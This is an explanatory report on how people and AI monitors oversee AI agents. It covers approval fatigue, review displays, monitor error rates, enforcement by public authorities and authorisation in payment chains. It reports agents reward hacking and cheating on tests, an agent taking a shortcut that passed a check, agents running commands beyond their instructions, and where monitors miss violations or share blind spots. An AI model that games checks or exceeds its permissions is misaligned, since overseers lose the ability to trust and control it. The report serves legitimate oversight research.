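None of these predictions comes from measured costs. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate. They also count the whole period in which an error could stay hidden as reviewer time, reasoning that the reviewer remains responsible throughout. This makes long-term work look almost impossible to verify. But a hospital that signs a five-year supply contract can check most of the terms on the first day, even though it has to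 wait to see whether the supplies arrive.

### Approval before each action

People have limited time for review and can use it at different points. If they approve each action before it takes effect, they see one proposed command or payment at a time while the agent waits. This can stop any single action that looks wrong, including an irreversible one, but it works poorly against an error spread over many steps that each look reasonable.

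*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction led to around ten actions, for a total of about 40. If a person took 15 seconds to approve each action, approving them all would take ten minutes, and the agent would have to wait whenever that person was away.

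Many users choose not to approve each of an agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving its actions, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

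Users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that they reviewed carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's engineers call this decline in attention "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

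The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. But even the early rate is low, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

People push back much more on plans than on commands. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Anthropic also estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans may just need more correction than commands, but they also let a reviewer judge the whole task with a single interruption.

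### Watching while the agent works

Someone who watches an agent sees its actions, screenshots and changes of plan as they happen. This doesn't hold up the agent, but it takes the person's attention for the whole run. Watching can keep an early mistake from spoiling later steps if the watcher notices in time, but it won't stop a payment that goes through in a second.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser while the user can follow along, take over or approve important actions. Each participant ran three tasks at once, and eight of the 12 said they wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

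Putting a pizza in an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. Collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and where they live affects the price. Only two people realised the agent had assumed this, one because it asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

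People can review an agent's work faster when they know what to look for. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent has to work out from video when a fruit fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The lead researcher starts by checking a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines don't alternate, the analysis is wrong. This check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading the agent's log.

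The plot doesn't reveal every error. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting the numbering can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs, the lines still alternate and the results look plausible.

### Review afterwards

A reviewer who waits until the agent has finished doesn't slow it down, and can see the result and the full record of how the agent got there. The reviewer can no longer prevent any of the agent's actions, but can still keep people from relying on a wrong answer, undo any actions that are reversible, and look for recurring mistakes.

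The record can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, when asked which two American presidents' birth cities lie farthest apart from west to east. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) dealt with this kind of volume by spot-checking and using rules of thumb. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, and they gave agents fairly small tasks, which are the easiest to review afterwards.

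Checking only the result is quicker but can miss a bad method. In another task at the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across all of them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. Passi and Singh's cases come from one laboratory and don't show how common such errors are.

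Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make the record easier to check. In their second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps;
- a short text with links to the evidence;
- a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The list took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer across all answers, compared with six and a half for each of the others. The summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

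The third study compared the standard display with a new one that combined the list with links into the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers per display, two right and two wrong, with about five minutes for each. They were correct 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

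With the new display, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence came from the green ticks beside each requirement, some of which were wrong because they repeated the agent's own account. All these estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

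If reviewers caught 13 of every 24 violations, the health authority would have to check about 370 orders, instead of 200, for its $10,000 penalty to deter the clinics. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, even checking all 1,000 orders wouldn't be enough.

### Whether machines can take over the checking

If people miss this much, it may be better to let machines check. Checking would then no longer be the bottleneck in the model, because machine checks also get cheaper as computing power grows.

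Catalini and colleagues reply that an agent and an AI checker are likely to share blind spots, so an organisation would believe it had verified more work than it had. Their model includes this as a "correlation penalty", which they assume is large but don't measure. They also stop counting a check, such as a software test, as verification once a machine can perform it, and treat it as ordinary automated work instead. Human time therefore limits verification by definition, and how much this matters in practice depends on how much work is left for people.

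Anthropic's experiment suggests that an automated check leaves less for human reviewers to catch than the model implies. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the human testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so adding human review would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells this product, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A more important limitation is that the researchers planted the dangerous commands, so the experiment can't show whether the checker tends to miss the same dangers the agent does. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment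 because users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

Automated checks work best when someone can state in advance what counts as an error. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof without anyone understanding how an agent found it. The biology laboratory's automated check on its fly analysis compared only the final numbers, and the faulty analysis passed. Someone who knew how biologists treat groups of animals had to notice the missing step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

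### Matching autonomy to the task

An agent's autonomy is a choice that people make separately from how capable the agent is, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* emphasises. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose basing that choice on the task. Three of the characteristics they list bear most directly on supervision:

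- verifiability, or how difficult and expensive it is to check the result;
- reversibility, or how far somebody can undo the effects;
- criticality, or how serious a failure would be.

An agent could have standing permission to do routine tasks with low stakes and reversible effects. For high-stakes tasks, it would get permission only for that task and only until the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. Long or critical tasks would need monitoring of the process as well as the result. If a result is too subjective or expensive to verify, Tomašev and colleagues would divide the task into smaller pieces until someone or something can check each one.

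They haven't tested the proposal. When a task is divided, each piece can pass its own check and still be inconsistent with the others, as when two programs number the same video frames differently. Someone still has to check that the pieces fit together.

Teams also have to make time for review. Under *HAIF* (2026), a similar framework for teams that combine people and agents, they include validation time in their plans and record how often reviewers accept bad work. Those records determine whether an agent gets more or less autonomy. Without them, a team might keep relying on an approval step that catches one error in seven.

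The hospital might give an agent two tasks. In the first, it places 200 repeat orders a month with approved suppliers, who accept returns. It gets 2% of them wrong, and each return costs $20, so mistakes cost $80 a month. Having a person on $60 an hour spend a minute approving each order would cost $200, which is more than the mistakes cost even if the reviewer caught them all. The hospital should let the agent order without approval and have someone look at 20 orders afterwards, for $20, in case the agent keeps making the same mistake.

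In the second task, the agent finds a new supplier and pays a non-refundable deposit of $30,000. If there is a 5% chance that the supplier is a fraud, the expected loss is $1,500. A specialist paid $100 an hour needs four hours to investigate, which costs $400. If the specialist catches half of the frauds, the investigation saves $750 on average and is worth doing. It has to happen before the payment, since a later review couldn't recover the money. But if the specialist approves requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the saving drops to about $200, which is less than the investigation costs. These sums leave out any harm to workers in the supplier's factory, which would justify a more thorough investigation.

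For the second task, the hospital can let the agent collect certificates and draft the contract without approval, because anyone can throw away a bad draft. The agent should need permission only to sign and pay. With only a few such requests a month, the specialist has time to read the factory's inspection report instead of the agent's summary.

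## AI models as monitors for firms and public authorities

Some firms and public authorities now have AI models read every record and pass only the suspicious cases to people. A specialist can read the inspection report on every new factory because only a few come up each month, but nobody has time to read the records of 100,000 routine orders. The models make mistakes, and when violations are rare, most of the cases they pass on can be false alarms.

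### From a record to a flag

An AI monitor needs the rule, usually in writing, and a record of what an agent did, which may include the user's request, the agent's commands and their results. The monitor, typically a language model, compares the two and returns a verdict, often with a reason and the step where the violation occurred. Some monitors return a score instead, and their operator sets the threshold for flagging a case. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

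The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with human testers. According to Anthropic, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, which might bias the verdict. Its instructions contain more than 20 rules against actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, a list of exceptions, and a description of the systems the user trusts. The model first answers only yes or no to whether a command should be blocked, and leans towards blocking. If it answers yes, it reviews the same record again and reasons about it before giving a final verdict. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

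A monitor can apply a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files in the folder is a "Team Reference Sheet" containing pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see. Nothing the assistant can read mentions the restriction, so it shares all three files.

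Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this kind and 60 harmless ones. The five AI models they tested committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. A filter that looked only at the content of each action judged 68.8% of the records correctly. A checker that could also look up the organisation's data on its documents and staff judged 93.0% correctly. Wu and Gong built both the checker and the data, so the second figure shows what is possible when that data is complete.

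How much of the record the monitor reads also matters. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk, took 100 correct runs, and planted single faults in them to produce 300 faulty runs. In one type of fault, the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. A fairly small model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Two-thirds of the faults left the reply unchanged, and the model flagged those runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so it did no better than guessing on them.

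When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. The model was still poor at checking the reply itself. Some runs contained one of four invented promises to the customer. The model caught one of the four every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. An even smaller model with the same instructions flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one, which makes it useless as a monitor.

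Someone also has to act on the flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, but the automated quality gate failed none of the conversations. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the AI monitor noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 were about order confirmations or the contents of the basket, but the scoring form had only three headings, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores, and it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or failed a fixed test.

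### Measured error rates and costs

In Anthropic's test of its check on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also let through 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete the work's history.

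A harder test of the same product produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios, which varied in how specific the user's request was and how much damage the agent could do. The system let through 115 of 142 commands that went too far (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%). The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the AI monitor, because Anthropic lets agents take some actions unchecked, such as editing files within a project. Another Claude model labelled the commands, with some human verification, so the labels may contain errors.

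Clear-cut violations are much easier to detect. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems they could pass by cheating, for instance by copying the expected test answers into the program. An AI monitor was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating.

Rules that require judgement are harder for AI monitors to apply. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, built a simulated flight-booking service with 20 rules. A program could check 16 of them mechanically, but the other four involved questions such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. An AI monitor found violations in 77% of cases, while human reviewers found them in 20%. The monitor missed four violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. The researchers then rescored their results with mechanical rules.

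False alarms also add up over a long task. The records that *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses for testing contain about 15 agent actions each, and one wrong flag is enough to mark the whole record as a violation. If each action has a probability p of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a false-alarm rate of 2% per action, a monitor would flag 26% of honest 15-step tasks at least once. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, it would flag about 6%.

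The monitoring itself is cheap. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small older model, processed an average of 1,160 tokens (short pieces of text) to judge an agent's final answer, and 4,960 to judge the full record. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, judging the full records of 100,000 orders would cost about $500. Calls to AI monitors took one to three seconds on average. *MCAIR* also describes a small classifier that scores the agent's internal activity in under a fifth of a millisecond, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial AI providers don't usually have.

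### When violations are rare

Most of the expense comes from paying people to review the flags. Suppose the clinics funded by the health authority place 100,000 orders a year, and 500 of those orders (0.5%) break the rule. If an AI monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other orders, it raises 450 correct flags and 1,990 false alarms. Only about 18% of its 2,440 flags are correct.

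The monitor saves a lot of money, even though it sounds like a bad one. At $40 a review, reviewing only the orders it flags costs $97,600, while reviewing every order would cost $4 million. Even if human reviewers never missed anything, spending the extra $3.9 million would catch only the 50 violations that the monitor missed. That is about $78,000 per violation, and few glove orders do that much damage.

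Reading every order also lets the authority set lower penalties. A clinic that gains $2,000 from a violation now has a 90% chance of being flagged. If reviewers confirm every correct flag, a penalty of $2,250 is enough to deter it, compared with $10,000 when the authority checked only a fifth of orders. If reviewers recognise only 13 of every 24 violations, as in the study of agents' records, the penalty has to be a little over $4,100. The authority still has to review flags, because fining clinics $2,250 for every flag would result in almost $4.5 million in wrongful fines.

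Anthropic's two-pass check shows how an operator can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations. The first pass alone has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of violations, while both passes together have a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and miss 17%. If these rates applied to the clinics' orders, the first pass alone would catch 467 violations and raise 8,458 false alarms, and reviewing the flags would cost $357,000. Both passes together would catch 415 violations and raise 398 false alarms, and the reviews would cost about $32,500. The authority would save around $6,200 in reviews for each additional violation it missed. That saving justifies missing some cases of torn gloves, but perhaps not of forced labour.

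The share of correct flags also depends on the agent, because some agents cheat more often than others. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported much higher rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

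If agents broke a firm's rules at these rates and the firm used the same monitor for all of them, the results per 10,000 actions would be as follows.

| Agent | Violations | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80 | 72 | 198 | 27% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 410 | 369 | 192 | 66% | 41 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5,090 | 4,581 | 98 | 98% | 509 |
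| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6,280 | 5,652 | 74 | 99% | 628 |

The monitor appears most accurate when the agent commits the most violations. Almost every flag against Gemini 3.8 Flash is right, but the monitor still misses 628 violations, nearly eight times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra would commit with no monitor. A firm using an agent like Gemini 3.8 Flash should switch agents before spending money on a better monitor.

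The rates in ordinary work will differ, because Gray Swan's scenarios all give the agent an opportunity to cheat. However, Gray Swan warns that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's open models were among the worst for reward hacking.

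IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes another test, CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Grok reached 78%. OpenAI has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test but not one of the two lowest on CheatBench. Both tests find large differences between models, but a firm that wants to know how often its agent will break the firm's purchasing rules has to test the agent on its own orders.

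### Checking the monitor

A hospital that uses one AI model to check another may not be able to tell whether the second model does its job. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, ran into this problem when they used an AI model to grade explanations that other models had written for Romanian bills. They cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models give higher scores to their own outputs. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might therefore be too lenient towards it.

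Catalini and colleagues worry about blind spots that a monitor shares with the model it checks. These can remain even if the monitor comes from a different company because, as Lucau and Voicu note, all commercial models may learn from similar data. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects agents with different tasks to make correlated errors because companies will probably build them on a handful of underlying models.

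A second monitor helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose the health authority adds a second monitor with the same error rates and reviews any order that either monitor flags. If their errors are independent, together they miss only five of the 500 violations, but the number of false alarms nearly doubles, to about 3,940, and reviews cost $177,400. If the second monitor also can't detect half of the violations that the first one misses, together they miss at least 25. The authority could instead review only the orders that both monitors flag. With independent errors, it would catch 405 violations with about 40 false alarms, for less than $18,000.

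Asking the same model several times is a poor substitute. Mohammadi asked the model for three verdicts on each run and took the majority. The majority verdict caught 84% of the faulty runs, slightly fewer than a single verdict did, and raised one false alarm.

Human checks can correct an AI monitor's false alarms more easily than its misses. NIST, the American standards agency, used an AI tool to search agents' records for cheating on benchmarks. It had people validate every case it counted, but acknowledges that the tool may have missed some. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a more serious version of this problem when it investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

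The health authority learns the monitor's false-alarm rate at no extra cost, because people already review every flag. To find out what the monitor misses, the authority has to review orders that the monitor passed. Only 50 of these 97,560 orders are violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would cost $40,000 to review and would probably contain none.

Planting known violations, as Mohammadi did, gives a better estimate for less money. If the authority adds 200 test orders that break the rule and the monitor flags 180, the true detection rate for orders like these is probably between 85% and 93%. But planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, and Mohammadi notes that the mix of planted faults was unlike the mistakes an agent makes by itself. Random checks are still worth some money because they can find violations of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

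Outsiders can also find faults that the monitor's owner has missed. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test its monitor with synthetic attacks, and used the results to improve it. Apollo then tested the improved monitor on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but let through about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Without the second set, nobody could have told whether the monitor had improved in general or only on the first set of attacks.

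### Tax, traffic and benefits

Public authorities have used automated monitors for years, mostly to decide where officials should look. The regional government of Valencia in Spain introduced SALER, a system that warns of financial irregularities in public procurement. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) report in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and can override them. In 2022 France's tax authority announced that software searching aerial photographs had found 20,356 undeclared swimming pools in nine departments, worth about €10 million in property tax. In New South Wales, AI examines roadside photographs for drivers holding phones, and trained staff review the suspicious ones before anyone is fined.

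Australia's welfare agency did much worse with a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The scheme compared the fortnightly income people had reported while claiming benefits with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the difference, the system divided the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

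Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Judged by that average, the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The error affects people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

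In approving a settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2021, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt used simple arithmetic and no AI. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have prevented the unlawful claims, because the agency lacked the fortnightly earnings it needed to apply the rule and treated an average as proof. It also left people to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from years before.

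### If authorities could detect almost everything

Enforcement today has many gaps, and many of them are arbitrary. A driver's chance of a speeding fine depends on where the cameras are, and a firm's chance of an audit may depend on how many inspectors its region can afford. An AI monitor that reads every record applies the same test to everyone. It also makes cheating less profitable, which matters to a clinic that follows the rules while its competitors buy from cheaper, unapproved suppliers.

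Kolt describes the risks if future AI agents detected and penalised even the smallest offences. People could no longer resist an unjust law by openly breaking it. Someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might be penalised before a judge had heard the case. Whoever controlled the monitors would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else. The error rates above suggest that perfect detection is still some way off, but imperfect detection can cause the same problems, because legislators wrote many rules expecting officials to catch only some offenders and overlook trivial cases.

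The size of the penalty is the easiest part to fix. If a driver who speeds has a 1% chance of a $200 fine, each offence costs $2 on average. If monitors raise the chance to 90%, the average cost rises 90-fold to $180, though no legislature voted for the increase. Keeping the average at $2 would require cutting the fine to about $2.20. A legislature may well want to deter speeding more strongly, but it should decide that openly.

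Officials' judgement is harder to reproduce. Goldsmith and Yang describe a trade-off between accountability and discretion, an official's freedom to choose among possible actions. When officials tailor decisions to individual cases, their decisions vary more and are harder for auditors to compare. Rigid rules are easier to audit but can oblige officials to do harm. Goldsmith and Yang give the example of mandatory arrest policies, which make police conduct more predictable even where an arrest makes matters worse. They also cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which a computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. An AI model trained on such records would have data on the decisions but not on the reasons for them.

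Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI shifts discretion instead of abolishing it. Software can take over routine detection, as in Valencia, and leave officials more time for difficult cases. This answers part of the objection, because an authority can detect a violation without punishing it. A benefits officer who sees that a claimant reported a change of address three days late can close the case with a note. Auditors can then review that decision, which they could not do if the officer had never noticed the delay.

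Some discretion also moves up to people who never meet a claimant. They decide which excuses count as exceptions and, by setting the monitor's threshold, how many innocent people will have to explain themselves. These choices affect more people than any single officer's decision, so the authority should publish and explain them. Near-complete detection is easiest to defend when the rule is clear, the records contain the necessary facts and the penalty reflects the higher chance of detection. The ban on undeclared swimming pools comes close to meeting these conditions. If officials routinely waive a rule for good reasons, it needs new written exceptions before anyone automates its enforcement.

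### Appeals and the correction of errors

The damage from a false alarm depends on what happens next. When Claude Code's check wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way and the user loses a few seconds. A false debt notice can take months to overturn, and a person who lives on benefits may have to repay the money in the meantime. An authority that relies on AI flags should therefore wait to collect the money until a person has reviewed any challenge. The reviewer needs the power to cancel the penalty and access to the original records, because the monitor's summary may contain the same mistake as the flag.

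A low number of successful appeals is weak evidence that a system is accurate, though authorities sometimes cite it. Suppose the health authority fined every clinic that the monitor flagged, and 10% of the 1,990 wrongly fined clinics appealed, all successfully. The authority would overturn 199 of its 2,440 fines, or 8%, although 82% of the fines were wrong. If it spent $4,000 to review 100 of the fines that clinics had not appealed, it would find that about 80 were wrong.

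Appeals also tend to correct one case at a time, while an automated system repeats the same error in every similar case. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal, set aside several Robodebt debts because a person's average income didn't prove what they had actually earned. The government didn't contest these decisions in a higher court and the tribunal didn't publish them, so other people with the same kind of debt never learned of them, and the scheme continued for more than two years. If a successful appeal had required the agency to find every debt it had calculated in the same way, Carney's first decision could have stopped the scheme.

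## Recording who authorised an action and blocking forbidden ones

If a clinic challenges a fine over an order placed by an AI agent, the invoice and bank statement aren't enough, because neither shows whether anyone authorised the agent to place it. A guard that blocks forbidden payments needs the same information before a payment is made, so that it can check the payment against what the clinic permitted.

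### What the record has to contain

To stop a bad glove order or trace it afterwards, the hospital has to know which agent placed it, for whom, under what permission, and through which other agents that permission passed. Many organisations can't tell which agent acted. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret code that gives a program access to a service. If five agents share a key, the bank's log shows the same key for all five, and cancelling it stops all of them. Other organisations let agents use an employee's login, so a payment made by an agent looks as if the employee made it.

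*Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that agents should never impersonate people. An access system would instead check each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority someone has given it.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. The same model can respond differently to the same request, and a company can run many copies of it at once. The hospital therefore also needs a log of the agent's actions. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that companies may have to keep the agent's inputs and outputs, the payment instruction, and the time of each step. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose storing such logs in a ledger that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. They would also tie the identity of every agent,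 including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner.

### One order passed through two agents

Suppose the hospital permits one glove order from an approved supplier, for no more than $40,000. The purchasing company's agent chooses the gloves and passes the payment to a second agent, which belongs to a payments firm. That agent's credential lets it pay any supplier up to $50,000.

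The buying agent picks the unvetted supplier at $34,000 and asks the second agent to pay. The amount is below the limit and the bank confirms that the credential is genuine, so the payment goes through. Every check has worked, but the hospital had forbidden the order. Its permission covered only approved suppliers, and the second agent's credential doesn't include that restriction.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an email example of the same loss. A user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the system converts this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service can then verify the permission correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

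Responsibility becomes hard to trace at the same point. The hospital's records show permission to use an approved supplier, the purchasing company's records show a request for payment, and the payments firm's records show a payment under its own credential. Without a shared reference, an investigator has to match the three by amount and time, and each organisation can argue that its own part worked properly. Who has to compensate whom is a separate legal question. Otsuka and colleagues find that logs are scattered in the same way in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, where a request to a tool includes no verifiable reference to the consent behind it.

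Longer delegation chains can lead to poorer judgement as well as lost records. Tomašev and colleagues warn that when a request breaks no obvious safety rule, each agent may pass it on without questioning whether it still matches what the principal wanted. They suggest designing agents to query ambiguous requests or ask a person.

The hospital's restriction only holds if each agent passes it on with the task. Security engineers require each agent in a chain to pass on no more authority than it received. The buying agent would give the second agent permission to make a single payment to a named, approved supplier, and attach the hospital's signed original permission. The bank could then check both. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain do this. One obstacle is that services have no common vocabulary for permissions. If the hospital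 allows "medical consumables" and the buying agent passes on "protective equipment", the bank's software can't easily determine whether the second permission is narrower.

Even when a permission is copied accurately, the copies can together authorise too much spending. If the buying agent asks two purchasing agents to find gloves and allows each to place one order of up to $40,000, both can stay within their limits while the hospital pays $80,000. Retrying a payment request that timed out can also make the hospital pay twice, because the first attempt may already have gone through.

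Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves the order before placing it. The agent has to check what is left and reserve it in a single step, or two agents could both reserve the last order. Each purchase also needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the supplier can recognise a duplicate. Ordinary payment software has worked this way for years, but an AI agent may react to a timeout by changing the quantity or switching to another supplier, which cannot recognise the order as a repeat.

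### Signed permissions and spending limits

The most developed tools come from payment companies. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed permissions called mandates. A digital signature lets others check who approved a document and whether anyone has changed it since. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the buyer is away works like this:

1. The buyer approves limits, such as a budget and a list of merchants, on a screen that no AI model controls. This creates an "open" mandate for one particular agent.
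2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket alone.
4. The merchant checks that the basket is the one it offered and that it meets the buyer's limits.
5. The company holding the buyer's card details checks the payment against the limits before releasing anything to pay with. The merchant's payment processor checks that the buyer authorised payment for this basket.

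AP2 requires ordinary program code for all of these checks because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. But it relies on that agent not to present the same open mandate to several merchants at once. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites an extension by Lan and colleagues that enforces single use of an open mandate.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification for proving what a buyer authorised, shows which limits a payment system can enforce. Software verifies the amount, the payee and the merchant when the agent pays. The product name, brand, colour and size are included only as context, so the software doesn't check them. If the hospital used VI, a payment to an unlisted supplier would fail, but a payment for gloves in the wrong size could be approved.

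Neither specification solves the problem of the two agents. Mastercard's chain runs from the card provider to the user to a single agent, and AP2's current scope excludes handovers between shopping agents. Both also leave dispute resolution to others, though their signed records could serve as evidence.

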